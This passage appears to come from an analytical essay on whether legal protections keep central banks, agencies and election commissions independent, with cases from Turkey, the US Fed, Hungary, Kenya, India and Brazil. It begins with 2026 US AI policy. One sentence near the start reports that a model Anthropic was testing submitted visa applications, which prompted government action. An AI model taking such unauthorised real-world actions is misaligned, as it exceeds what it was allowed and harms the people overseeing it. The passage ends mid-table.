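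Critics with otherwise different views have objected to officials' discretion. A free-market critic at RealClearMarkets (2026) feared that the order's vague terms would let bureaucrats keep rebuilding the vetting process. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, attacked the order as an elaborate bureaucracy. Some technology companies that had backed Trump's hands-off approach began to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

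Policy kept shifting in the autumn. The companies' September accord put more weight on self-regulation, and the White House task force took its first action in October after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, as *Trump AI directive sparks questions* reports (Gold, 2026). Being able to change policy quickly is useful when a technology moves this fast, but it also means a developer cannot know in June which rules will apply in October, or whether a rival will face the same ones.

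Conner would let the president keep some power to stop a model. He suggests that Congress could allow the executive to restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses the action, courts can review it and perhaps Congress can overrule it. The Treasury's power over the Bank of England has a similar safeguard, since ministers can act at once but soon need Parliament's consent. Conner's proposal would leave the decision with an elected leader and force that leader to defend it in public.

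## Whether legal protection keeps bodies alive and independent

Like any legal protection, Conner's proposal would still depend on a rule holding when a government wants to break it. Researchers have tested how well such rules hold mainly by studying central banks, whose laws are easy to compare across countries, and agencies that governments later closed. Their results suggest that legal protection slows governments down and makes some attacks harder, but that its strength is a poor predictor of how free a body is from political pressure.

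### What a legal score measures

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the independence that central bank laws gave in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared these scores with how often each country replaced its governor, reasoning that a governor who expects to last a year is unlikely to defy the government. Legal independence and governor turnover were almost completely unrelated.

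| Country | Legal score, 1980s | Changes of governor in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 1 |
| United States | 0.48 | 1 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 4 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 10 |
| Britain | 0.27 | 1 |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 2 |

Turkey's central bank law scored almost as high for independence as America's, but Turkey changed governors four times as often. Argentina's law gave governors four-year terms, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Over the four decades, they lasted about 13 months on average. Belgium had one of the weakest laws of any industrial country, but inflation of only 5%.

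The law did seem to matter in richer countries. Among the 21 industrial countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation, while the 51 developing countries showed no such pattern. The link in industrial countries came from legal limits on lending to the government. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no measurable difference.

The score is a weak test of removal for cause because half of it depends on limits on lending and only a fifth on rules about the governor. Dismissal is one of four such rules. A country that replaced dismissal at will with removal only for reasons unrelated to policy would gain about 0.04 points. Studies that use this kind of score therefore test many central bank rules together, and finding no overall effect is little evidence about any one of them.

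Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence too. An obedient governor may stay for decades, and a governor may lose the job because inflation is high. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, followed governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and estimated that the chance of being replaced in a given year rose with inflation, elections and political instability. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries.

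*When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010) looked only at governors who left before their legal terms ended, and again found that political instability raised the risk of early departure. But these early departures include governors who fell ill or resigned over a scandal, as well as those whom politicians forced out.

### Political appointments and public pressure

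Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, tried to separate these motives. They read press reports on 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024 and judged 38% of them to be political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Countries with stronger central bank laws did not have a smaller share of political changes.

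The researchers used their own judgement to decide which changes of governor were political, and many of the changes they call political broke no law. In some, a governor's term ended normally and the government chose a loyal successor. Half of the governors who arrived in a political change had once belonged to a party, compared with 18% of the others. Rules that allow removal only for cause cannot stop a government from choosing a loyal successor, because they protect only the person already in the job.

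After a political change, interest rates fell and inflation rose, but the economy grew faster for a while. This is roughly the short-term gain that, in theory, tempts governments to break their promises about inflation.

Governments can also influence a central bank without changing its governor. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, extends the data into 2019 and finds that 39% of the banks had faced pressure at least once by then. Strong legal protection did not make pressure less frequent. Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted, perhaps because people feared the bank would give in next time.

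This measure's main weakness is that analysts can report only the pressure they notice. A government has no reason to publicly pressure a bank that already obeys, so a strong law might lead to both more public disputes and more independent decisions. The lack of a link between legal protection and reported pressure therefore does not prove that the law is useless.

Two studies reach different conclusions about how populist governments, which claim to speak for ordinary people against a self-serving elite, treat central banks. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 reports by analysts. They found that populists put more public pressure on central banks than other governments did and more often got lower interest rates, without having to change the law. Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central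 banks to cut rates, paper finds* puts the reduction at about 0.3 percentage points for the most populist governments. Financial markets sometimes deterred populists. Like Binder's reports, these miss pressure that stays private.

In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. They found that when populist rhetoric rose within a country, its central bank's legal independence score tended to fall. The fall was 4.6 points out of 100 on one index and 11.7 on another, so the size of the effect depends heavily on who scores the laws. Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove governors early. The law may have deterred them, or pressure may have worked well enough that they didn't need to.

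Thies (2022), in *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, used a different measure of populism and concluded that populism poses no direct threat to central banks, though left-wing populists may weaken the banks' legal protection. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the size of these effects.

Central bank laws have lasted well. Romelli (2024), in *New data and recent trends in central bank independence*, examined laws in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023 and counted 279 reforms that increased independence and 91 that reduced it. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, report 35 increases and seven reductions since 2016, but note that Ana Carolina Garriga finds numerous reversals in the past two decades. These figures count only changes to the law, so they miss cases where a government puts informal pressure on the governor.

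### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

President Richard Nixon repeatedly pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Burns, a friend and fellow Republican, reportedly gave in. The Fed's legal protection stayed in place, and Burns kept his job.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) estimates how such pressure affects prices. Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to collect more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

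A president may also call the Fed for advice in a recession, so contact alone does not show pressure. Drechsel's statistical model assumes that the jump in contacts in late 1971 was mainly political, and uses it to identify pressure in other years. The model suggests that if a president pressed half as hard as Nixon for six months, prices a decade later would be about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. Output and unemployment would hardly change, so the president would gain little from the looser monetary policy.

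Drechsel defines political pressure as a rise in contacts together with lower interest rates and higher prices, so the method can estimate how much prices rise but cannot test whether they rise at all. It also relies heavily on evidence from one president and one chair, though adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave similar results. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), put the figure above 8%.

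The finding on growth conflicts with Bolhuis and colleagues, who found a short boom after political changes of governor. Most of their political changes happened in emerging markets, and a new governor may change policy more than a few telephone calls do. Either way, a law that keeps a governor in office does not guarantee that the governor will resist political pressure.

### Turkey's dismissed governors

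Turkey is often cited as an example of a strong law that failed to protect a central bank, but the law changed before the dismissals at the bank began. Binder gives the bank a legal score of 0.9, higher than about 90% of the banks in the study, yet it faced political pressure in 60% of quarters. The legal score comes from data that end in 2012.

After a financial crisis in 2001, Turkey passed a law that gave the central bank much more independence. The next three governors all served full five-year terms, the last ending in 2016. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan led the government for most of that time and often demanded lower interest rates. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, a decree let Erdoğan appoint the governor on his own. He dismissed a governor for the first time a year later.

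The Signal (2025) reports that Erdoğan removed five central bank governors in five years. That count is slightly too high, because one of the five, Hafize Gaye Erkan, resigned in February 2024 after press reports about her family. Bolhuis and colleagues do not count her departure as political. The Signal also reports that Erdoğan clashed with Turkey's top court in 2024 over the power to fire governors.

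The dismissal of Naci Ağbal did the most visible damage. He had become governor in November 2020 and raised the main interest rate from 10.25% to 19%. Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, fired him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. The currency fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting the rate in September, to 14% by the end of the year and 8.5% by early 2023.

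Official inflation was 16% when Ağbal lost his job and peaked at more than 85% in October 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also raised energy and food prices, but inflation in the euro area peaked at just under 11%, so the war explains only a small part of the rise in Turkey. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan accepted a return to ordinary policy. The central bank had raised its interest rate to 50% by March 2024, and inflation had fallen to about 31% by the end of 2025.

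Turkey's history therefore gives some support to the idea that legal protection works. Under the 2001 law, governors kept their jobs despite a powerful politician's complaints, and dismissals began soon after the law changed. But Erdoğan also had much more power in 2018 than in 2003, which explains both the decree and the dismissals. A stronger law might have kept the governors in office for another year or two.

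Turkey's experience also shows that markets are a limited defence. Demiralp (2024), in *Silence is golden*, found that public demands for low rates can backfire by unsettling the currency and inflation expectations. The lira fell sharply more than once, but Erdoğan changed course only after the election.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Presidents have pressured the Fed for decades. *Political pressure and markets reaction* describes the Bush administration's sustained pressure on Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, before the 1992 election. Donald Trump was unusual in openly threatening to fire Jerome Powell, the chair he had nominated in 2017.

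On 21 April 2025, days after writing that Powell's termination could not come fast enough, Trump called him a "major loser" for not cutting interest rates. American shares fell 2.4% that day, the dollar reached a three-year low and long-term government bonds lost value. The next day Trump said that he had no intention of firing Powell, and shares recovered. In July, reports that Trump was about to fire Powell pushed shares down for about an hour, until he denied the reports.

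All three rarely fall together, since investors normally buy American government bonds when shares drop. Some investors were probably worried about the Fed. But Trump had also announced large tariffs that April, so the fall does not isolate the effect of the threat. The July reaction is clearer evidence because it began with the reports and faded with the denial.

In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had sent the Fed subpoenas and threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates. A criminal case is a way around the rule that an official can be removed only for cause, since the official may resign to avoid a trial. This time the markets were calm. Gold rose to a record, but shares ended the next trading day slightly higher. More resistance came from the Republican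 senator Thom Tillis, who promised to oppose every Fed nominee until the matter was settled.

The Fed cut its main interest rate three times between September and December 2025, by a total of 0.75 percentage points. The job market was weakening, which is an ordinary reason to cut rates, and Trump had wanted far deeper cuts. Outsiders cannot tell whether Trump's pressure affected the Fed's decisions.

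Trump could also replace the chair lawfully by waiting. In January 2026 he named Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, as his choice for the job, and Powell's term as chair ended that May. The chair has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, so a president who wants to control policy needs to fill several more seats.

The Fed's members now have firmer legal protection than before the dispute, because the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Cook*. That protection does not cover subpoenas, public insults or the choice of a new chair every four years.

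### How often governments close agencies

Researchers who study agency closures usually report a survival rate, the share of agencies that still exist after a given time. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies at different times and closes 20 before they are five years old. Of the remaining 80, 20 have just turned five when the study ends, so researchers can follow only the other 60 for another five years. The government closes 15 of those, or a quarter. The ten-year survival rate is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. Subtracting the 35 closures from 100 would give 65%, which is too high because it counts the 20 young agencies as if they had all reached their tenth year.

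Estimates of how long agencies survive depend on which agencies are counted. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) listed 175 American agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 were gone by the end of 1997. Kaufman's list left out every agency that opened and closed between his two dates, which made government look more permanent than it was.

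Lewis also estimated each agency's yearly risk of closure and found that political turnover raised it, because new leaders often opposed what an agency's founders had wanted. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), he found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had shielded them from presidents, for example with boards and fixed terms. One weakness is that researchers must judge whether a merger or reorganisation counts as the end of an agency. Congress may also give the best protection to the agencies it values most, which would last longer anyway.

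Daniel Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same post-war American agencies to ask when closure is most likely. They argued that politicians learn about an agency from its occasional failures and need time to see enough of them, so the risk of closure rises at first and falls later. Tight budgets also raise the risk. But the risk for older agencies might also fall because the weakest have already closed.

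British studies have found something different. *Credibility and Agency Termination under Parliamentarism* (Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty, 2016) tracked public bodies from 1985 to 2008. Bodies with a board of several members lasted longer than those with a single head, and so did bodies whose work depended on governments keeping their promises, such as regulators. A change of government had no clear effect, but power changed parties only once in those years, in 1997, so the data could hardly show one.

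*The Politics of Agency Death* (Oliver James, Nicolai Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) examines the executive agencies that British departments began setting up in the late 1980s to run services such as issuing passports. It found only weak evidence that a new governing party closed more of them. The agencies were at greater risk from new ministers, who wanted to make a mark by closing what a predecessor had created. Most of these agencies had no statute of their own, so the study cannot show whether a statute would have protected them.

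In the United States, a hostile change of leadership seems to be the greatest danger, and protective design reduces it. In Britain, the evidence that having a board affects a body's survival is stronger than the evidence that a change of party does. Neither the American nor the British studies isolate the effect of a statute well, but two closures after Britain's 2010 change of government suggest what a statute can do.

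The Sustainable Development Commission, which monitored the government's environmental record, had no basis in statute. Ministers announced in July 2010 that they would stop funding it, and it closed the following March. Ministers announced the abolition of the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, in August 2010. It stayed open until March 2015 because it was a statutory body and ministers needed an act of Parliament to abolish it, though it had passed its own auditing work to private firms by the end of 2012.

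Survival rates don't capture this kind of gradual loss of capacity. A count based only on statutes would include the US Office of Technology Assessment as a surviving body, because Congress never repealed the law that created it.

### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary's Fiscal Council would also count as a survivor, although it lost its staff within weeks of criticising Viktor Orbán's budget plans in November 2010. Its three members had nine-year terms, but these did not help because they only limited when the government could replace the members, and the government targeted the office instead. Parliament had created the council by ordinary law and could change it the same way.

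The courts offered little protection. That same November, Orbán's majority barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, after the court struck down a retroactive tax. The original council also had few allies outside the economics profession.

Orbán's majority then gave the new council stronger legal protection than the old one had. Under the constitution that took effect in January 2012, Parliament cannot pass a budget without the council's consent, and the president may dissolve Parliament if there is no budget by the end of March. The new council's chair, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in Orbán's first government, but a legal index would probably still record the new protection as a large gain in independence.

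The constitution gave officials chosen under Orbán a possible veto over his successors' budgets, but it did not make the council a stricter judge of his own. Legal protection preserves any body it covers, including one that the government has already captured. This is one reason to judge a law's protections together with its rules for filling the protected posts.

### Separating the law from the politics behind it

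Even a strong link between legal protection and independence might not mean that the protection causes the independence, because governments that respect oversight bodies are also more willing to protect them by law. Critics raised this objection to the early studies of central banks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* explains. A country that already wants stable prices may create an independent central bank, and would have had low inflation without one.

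An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 50 governments respect oversight bodies and 50 do not. Forty of the respectful governments pass a protective law, but only ten of the others do. The law has no effect, so respectful governments attack their oversight bodies 10% of the time and the others 50% of the time, whether or not they passed it.

| | Respectful governments | Other governments | Attacks | Share attacked |
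|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a protective law | 40 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 18% |
| Without one | 10 | 40 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 42% |

A researcher who did not know which governments were respectful would wrongly conclude that the law cut attacks by more than half. Researchers could also miss a useful law's effect if legislators write the strongest laws where they expect the worst attacks.

One way around the problem is to study laws adopted under outside influence. Romelli studied 154 countries between 1972 and 2017 in *The political economy of reforms in central bank design* and found that reforms often followed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or similar reforms in neighbouring countries. A government that changes its law to get a loan may respect central bankers no more than it did before. If its central bank governors then stay in office longer than those in similar countries without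 a loan, the law is part of the reason. But countries that need such loans are usually in crisis, which makes a fair comparison hard to find.

The Central Bank of West African States offers a better case. A single reform in 2010 raised its legal score from 0.36 to 0.81 for all eight countries it serves, so no one government's attitude can explain the change. Researchers could check whether governments interfered less with the bank's appointments and lending after the reform. Inflation would be a poor test because the bank's currency is pegged to the euro.

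Studies that follow changes in law over time are more convincing than comparisons between countries, since a country's culture changes slowly. Most of the recent ones find that inflation falls when a central bank's legal independence rises, according to Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026). But the law may not be the cause, since a new government may bring in both a better law and a stronger dislike of inflation.

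Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) found in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that central bank reforms reduced inflation most in countries where courts and legislatures placed moderate limits on the executive. Governments under weak limits could ignore the new law, and those under strong limits already had fairly good policy. If the same holds for other oversight bodies, legal protection helps most where a government can break the rules but would face some consequences for doing so.

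The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* allows another test of whether legal protection preserves independence. It removed protection against dismissal at dozens of American agencies, for constitutional reasons unrelated to how well each was working. Researchers can compare these agencies with others whose heads presidents could always dismiss, and count dismissals, withdrawn reports and reversed decisions before and after June 2026. If independence falls only at the agencies that lost protection, the protection probably helped preserve it. Trump began firing protected officials in early 2025, so the comparison would have to start before then.

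Evidence is hardest to collect on attacks that never happened. If a minister drops a plan to fire a regulator because lawyers say it would fail in court, the law has protected the regulator, but no dataset records it. Cabinet papers and interviews with former officials could reveal such cases. Without them, studies of dismissals will tend to underrate legal protection, because they include only the governments that fired regulators despite it.

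## What keeps the trust of winners and losers

A law that keeps an election commissioner in office cannot make the losing side trust the count. Some people expect competent work to earn that trust, while others think losers trust a process only when their own side took part in it. Election commissions offer the best evidence on this, because every election creates a new group of losers, and pollsters often ask them whether the count was fair.

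### The winner-loser gap

The winner-loser gap is the difference in trust between people who voted for the winning side and people who voted for the losing side. Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues studied many democracies in *Losers' Consent* (2005) and found that losers were less satisfied with democracy and trusted government less, and that the gap was wider in new democracies. A democracy can tolerate a wide gap as long as the losers consent, meaning that they are willing to accept the result and try again at the next election.

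Part of the gap in trust between winners and losers is reasonable, since losers expect policies they dislike. But the gap makes trust a poor measure of a commission's work, because trust can rise or fall when the winner changes, even if the officials do the same job. The Pew Research Center asked American voters after the last two presidential elections whether officials had run the elections well.

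| Election | Winner's voters who said yes | Loser's voters who said yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Biden beat Trump | 94% | 21% | 73 points |
| 2024, Trump beat Harris | 93% | 84% | 9 points |

Approval of how the election was run rose among Trump's voters from 21% in 2020 to 93% in 2024, even though largely the same state and county offices ran both elections. Most of Kamala Harris's voters also approved in 2024 despite losing, so defeat alone cannot explain the low figure in 2020. Harris conceded the day after the vote, while Trump never accepted the 2020 result. This suggests that a losing candidate's behaviour matters more to supporters than the loss itself, although the pandemic had also changed how Americans voted in 2020, which makes the two elections harder to compare.

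*Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections* (Donovan and Bowler, 2026) summarises several new studies of the gap in confidence between winners and losers. In Brazil in 2022, supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro who expected to lose had less confidence in the election. In Austria, the right-wing populist Freedom Party won the most seats in 2024 but the other parties kept it out of government, and winning may have lowered its supporters' confidence instead of raising it as usual. Voters' confidence seems to depend on whether their party holds power as well as on whether it comes first.

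### Independent in law and in practice

Independent commissions are now the most common way of running elections (van Ham and Lindberg 2015), but early evidence on whether they create trust was discouraging. Sarah Birch's *Electoral institutions and popular confidence in electoral processes* (2008) compared 28 elections and found that people had less confidence where the commission was formally independent.

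This probably does not mean that independence destroys trust. Many countries created an independent commission because their elections had gone badly, while some of the most trusted elections are run by ordinary civil servants. In Germany the interior ministry appoints the official in charge of federal elections, and 95% of Germans say votes are usually counted fairly. Van Ham and Garnett report in *Building Better Electoral Management?* that studies of single regions tend to find that independent commissions help, while global studies find a weak or even negative relationship. Comparing neighbours with similar histories removes some of the distortion caused by countries' different starting points.

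Results differ even within Latin America. *Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections*, a study of 18 countries there, found that people had more confidence in electoral commissions that were independent, professional and free of party ties. Rosas (2010), in *Trust in elections and the institutional design of electoral authorities*, surveyed legislators and citizens and found that legislators trusted elections more where the commission was autonomous, but that the effect was much weaker among citizens. Politicians deal with the commission and know who runs it, but most voters have no reason to learn how its members got their jobs.

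*Getting away with foul play?* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017), the largest of these studies, covers 1,047 national elections between 1990 and 2012. About two-thirds of the countries had a formally independent commission. Formal independence had no significant effect on the quality of elections, measured by the amount of vote-buying, intimidation, violence and ballot-stuffing, but actual independence had a large effect. Moving from a government-controlled commission to a fully impartial one went with an improvement of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The true effect may be smaller, because country experts rated both the elections and the commissions, and an expert who thinks an election was crooked is likely to mark down the commission too.

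Courts, journalists and civic groups can partly make up for a weak election commission. Birch and Van Ham found that independent courts and free civic groups improved elections most where the commission was least independent, and made no clear difference once the commission was fairly impartial. Free media kept helping up to a higher level of impartiality. In The Gambia, where the government controlled the commission, officials planned to let people vote in the 2005 by-elections even if their names were missing from the main register. Opposition parties sued, and the High Court blocked this the day before the vote.

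Research summarised in Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* (2019) found that electoral commissions that are more independent in practice run better elections, but that their legal design is only weakly related to how independent they are in practice. The studies of regulators and central banks found much the same.

### Effects on public trust

Voters tend to trust elections more when the electoral commission is more independent, though better elections do not automatically produce more trust. Kerr and Lührmann (2016), in *Public Trust in Elections*, combined surveys of 59,904 people about 47 elections with expert ratings of each commission's actual independence from 0 to 4. Respondents rated how often votes were counted fairly from 1 to 4. Each extra point of independence went with 0.33 points more trust, and having voted for the winner went with 0.30 points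 more. Trust would therefore be about 1.2 points higher under the most independent commission in the sample than under the least independent, four times the difference associated with voting for the winner.

This gives some support to the view that losers can recognise a fair process. But the study did not test whether the gap in trust between winners and losers is smaller where the commission is independent. An impartial commission might raise trust equally on both sides and leave the gap unchanged.

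Free media reduced trust by 0.43 points for each point on a media freedom scale from 0 to 3. Where journalists rarely criticised the government, people trusted the count about equally whether or not the commission was independent. Where journalists were freest, predicted trust rose from below 2 to above 3 as commissions became more independent, although the statistical test for this contrast was inconclusive. Rwandans rated their count at 3.1 and Ghanaians at 2.6, though Ghana had far freer elections. High trust may therefore mean only that nobody has been allowed to report the problems, and a commission should not aim for the highest trust score.

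Across 38 democracies, Donovan and Bowler found a correlation of 0.47 between public confidence in elections and experts' ratings of their quality. Squared, that figure means that rated quality accounts for about 22% of the variation in confidence between countries. The link fades when the sample includes countries that are not democracies. Findings from American studies published in 2026 differ on whether better administration raises confidence. Ritter found that voters on the losing side had more confidence where their county ran elections well, but DeRagon and Tolbert found no link between a state's performance and its residents' confidence. Voters may notice long queues and broken machines at their own polling station more than their state's average performance.

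### Kenya's divided commission

On 15 August 2022, the chair of Kenya's electoral commission, Wafula Chebukati, declared that William Ruto had beaten Raila Odinga in the presidential election by 50.5% to 48.9%. Four of the other six commissioners disowned the result and called the last stage of the count "opaque". President Uhuru Kenyatta, who supported Odinga, had appointed the four less than a year earlier.

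The next day the four objected that the candidates' percentages added up to 100.01%, and said the extra 0.01% represented about 142,000 votes. Some 14 million votes were cast, so 0.01% is about 1,400 votes, and the excess came from rounding.

Kenyans could check the result without relying on either group. At each of 46,229 polling stations, officials had filled in a results form in front of the parties' agents. The commission had put scans of almost all the forms online within days, so anyone could add them up. A group of Kenyan observers had also collected results from a random sample of about 1,000 polling stations and estimated Ruto's share at 50.7%, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The margin was too wide to show who had won such a close race, but the estimate made a large fraud unlikely.

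Odinga went to the Supreme Court, which has only 14 days to decide a presidential petition. The court's staff compared the online forms with the originals and recounted the ballots from 15 polling stations. On 5 September the judges unanimously upheld the result, noting that the four commissioners had offered no evidence that anyone had altered it. Odinga had reason to take the court seriously. In 2017 it had annulled Kenyatta's victory over him, partly because the commission would not open its servers to inspection.

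Odinga said he disagreed with the 2022 ruling but respected it. Within months, he was again calling the election stolen and leading protests against Ruto. The published forms and the ruling helped Kenya through the most dangerous weeks, but they did not win the losing side's lasting consent.

The commission fared worse. Three of the four dissenters resigned, a tribunal removed the fourth, and the terms of Chebukati and the two remaining commissioners ended in January 2023. The government and opposition quarrelled over who should choose the successors, and a court case caused further delay. A new chair, Erastus Ethekon, and six new commissioners took office only in July 2025. Until then the commission could not hold by-elections, and it missed a constitutional deadline for reviewing constituency boundaries. The new members have about two years to prepare for the general election of August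 2027, less than half the usual time between elections.

### India's appointments and voter rolls

India's governments had long chosen election commissioners on their own. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that, until Parliament passed a law on the subject, a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should advise on appointments. That December Parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes. In February 2025 Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, recorded his dissent when the committee chose Gyanesh Kumar as chief election commissioner. A challenge to the law was still before the Supreme Court in 2026.

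The chief election commissioner is as hard to remove as a Supreme Court judge, so the opposition has more reason to distrust an appointment that it could not undo even if it won an election.

In August 2025 Gandhi alleged that the electoral roll for one part of a constituency in Bengaluru contained about 100,000 false entries. The commission told him to repeat the claim under oath or apologise. Gandhi's team said the check had taken months because the commission gives parties rolls that computers cannot easily search. The commission says releasing searchable rolls would invite misuse. In December 2024 the government had changed the rules to restrict public access to video from polling stations. The commission later told officials to delete the video after 45 days unless someone had challenged the result in court. Protecting voters' privacy is a fair reason for some limits, but a commission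 gives its critics another reason to doubt it when it makes its work harder to check and then demands proof from them.

A dispute over voter deletions in the Indian state of Bihar led to more openness. In June 2025 India's Election Commission began to rebuild the state's electoral roll, and by August it had dropped about 6.5 million of 79 million names, saying these people had died, moved away or registered twice. Opposition parties feared that poor people, Muslims and migrant workers would lose their votes because they were less likely to have the right documents. On 14 August the Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the missing names with the reason for each deletion, so that people could check and appeal. The final roll had about 74 million names.

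Surveys by Lokniti, an Indian research programme, found that the share of people with high trust in the commission fell from about half in 2019 to 28% in 2024. Narendra Modi's party led the government after both elections, so a change of winner cannot explain the fall. The fall also came before the quarrels over the rolls. The appointments law may have contributed, but two surveys cannot show how much.

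### Brazil's electoral court fights back

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes the detailed election rules, runs the vote and judges disputes about it. When Bolsonaro attacked its voting machines before the 2022 election, the court first responded by being more open. It gave parties and outside experts more time to inspect the machines' software and invited the armed forces to join a transparency committee. The military sent the court dozens of questions, which Bolsonaro used as further grounds for suspicion.

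Under Alexandre de Moraes, who became its president in August 2022, the court also used orders and penalties. Ten days before the runoff, it gave itself the power to make online platforms remove false claims about the election within two hours. The court's president could extend such an order to identical posts without a new complaint. Lula won by 1.8 percentage points. Bolsonaro's party then asked the court to void the runoff votes from more than half of the machines. It refused to extend its complaint to the first round, in which the same machines had recorded votes and the party had won more seats in the lower house than any other. Moraes fined the party's coalition 22.9 million reais, more than $4 million, for bringing the case in bad faith. In June 2023 the court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 over his meeting with foreign diplomats.

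Critics say these actions made the court a party to the fight, since it was judging attacks on itself and Moraes was supervising a Supreme Court investigation of Bolsonaro's circle while also being one of that circle's targets. Its defenders reply that the danger was real. Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the main government buildings in January 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. Both sides may be right. Removing calls for violence and punishing a frivolous lawsuit are easier to defend than letting one judge decide what millions of people may read about his own court.

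In Brazil's runoff of 25 October 2026, Lula beat Bolsonaro's son Flávio by 51.79% to 48.21%, and Flávio refused to concede (Fonseca, *Brazil Runoff Loser Refuses to Concede*, 2026). This time the complaint concerned a real decision. At 5.01 p.m., just as voting was due to end, the Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin, who had once been Lula's lawyer, extended it by two hours. Lula's coalition had requested the extension and had reported a shortage of buses for voters. The extension applied only to polling stations that were still open, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son's case* (2026). Flávio's campaign had itself asked for longer hours in places with floods and power cuts.

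Flávio Bolsonaro argued that the extension treated voters unequally and said he would ask the courts to annul the election (Senado Notícias, *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação*, 2026). His complaint about unequal treatment was fair, and the electoral authorities admitted that the extension had caused "difficulties" (Europa Press, *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales en Brasil*, 2026). But the extension could hardly have changed the result. Two days after the vote, Sputnik Brasil reported the court's count of 34,393 votes cast in the extra time (*TSE confirma que menos de 35 mil votos foram registrados durante prorrogação*, 2026). Lula led by 4.4 million votes (Imirante, *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição*, 2026), so even if every late vote had gone to him, they would make up less than 1% of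 his lead.

Jair Bolsonaro had appointed the electoral court's new president, Kassio Nunes Marques, to the Supreme Court in 2020, and in 2023 Nunes Marques had voted against barring Bolsonaro from office. He now said that the extension had not changed the result. Two days later he promised to answer every challenge through due process and did not mention the loser's letter attacking the election (Maia, 2026, *Nunes Marques diz que explicará eleição 'dentro do devido processo legal'*). The Supreme Court justice Gilmar Mendes was blunter. He called the fraud claims "in vain" and cited audits in every state and 179 observers from the Organization of American States, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026).

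Donald Trump joined in the accusations of electoral fraud in Brazil, but several right-wing leaders in the region, including the presidents of Chile and Paraguay, congratulated Lula. *Las acusaciones sin pruebas de fraude electoral en Brasil* (Pérez Galindo, 2026) found no proof for the accusations.

In a November poll by Quaest, 61% of Brazilians called the election clean and fair and 30% called it rigged. Among people with no political camp, the figures were 61% and 22% (Jornal de Brasília's *61% dizem que eleições foram limpas e justas; 30%, fraudadas, aponta Quaest* (2026)). After the riots of January 2023, about 40% had told another pollster, AtlasIntel, that they did not believe Lula had won. The difference might reflect the calmer reply, the wider margin or the different question, so it is weak evidence that restraint works better than force. The polls do suggest that four years of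 forceful defence had not ended the doubts.

### Attacked by both sides

Officials attacked by both sides sometimes say this proves they are neutral. Whether it does depends on when parties attack. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a commission is equally likely to be fair or biased, then observes one of three things. The percentages are invented.

| What the outsider observes | Chance of this if the commission is fair | Chance if it is biased | Chance that it is fair, given the observation |
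|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties attack, and they attack whatever it does | 90% | 90% | 50% |
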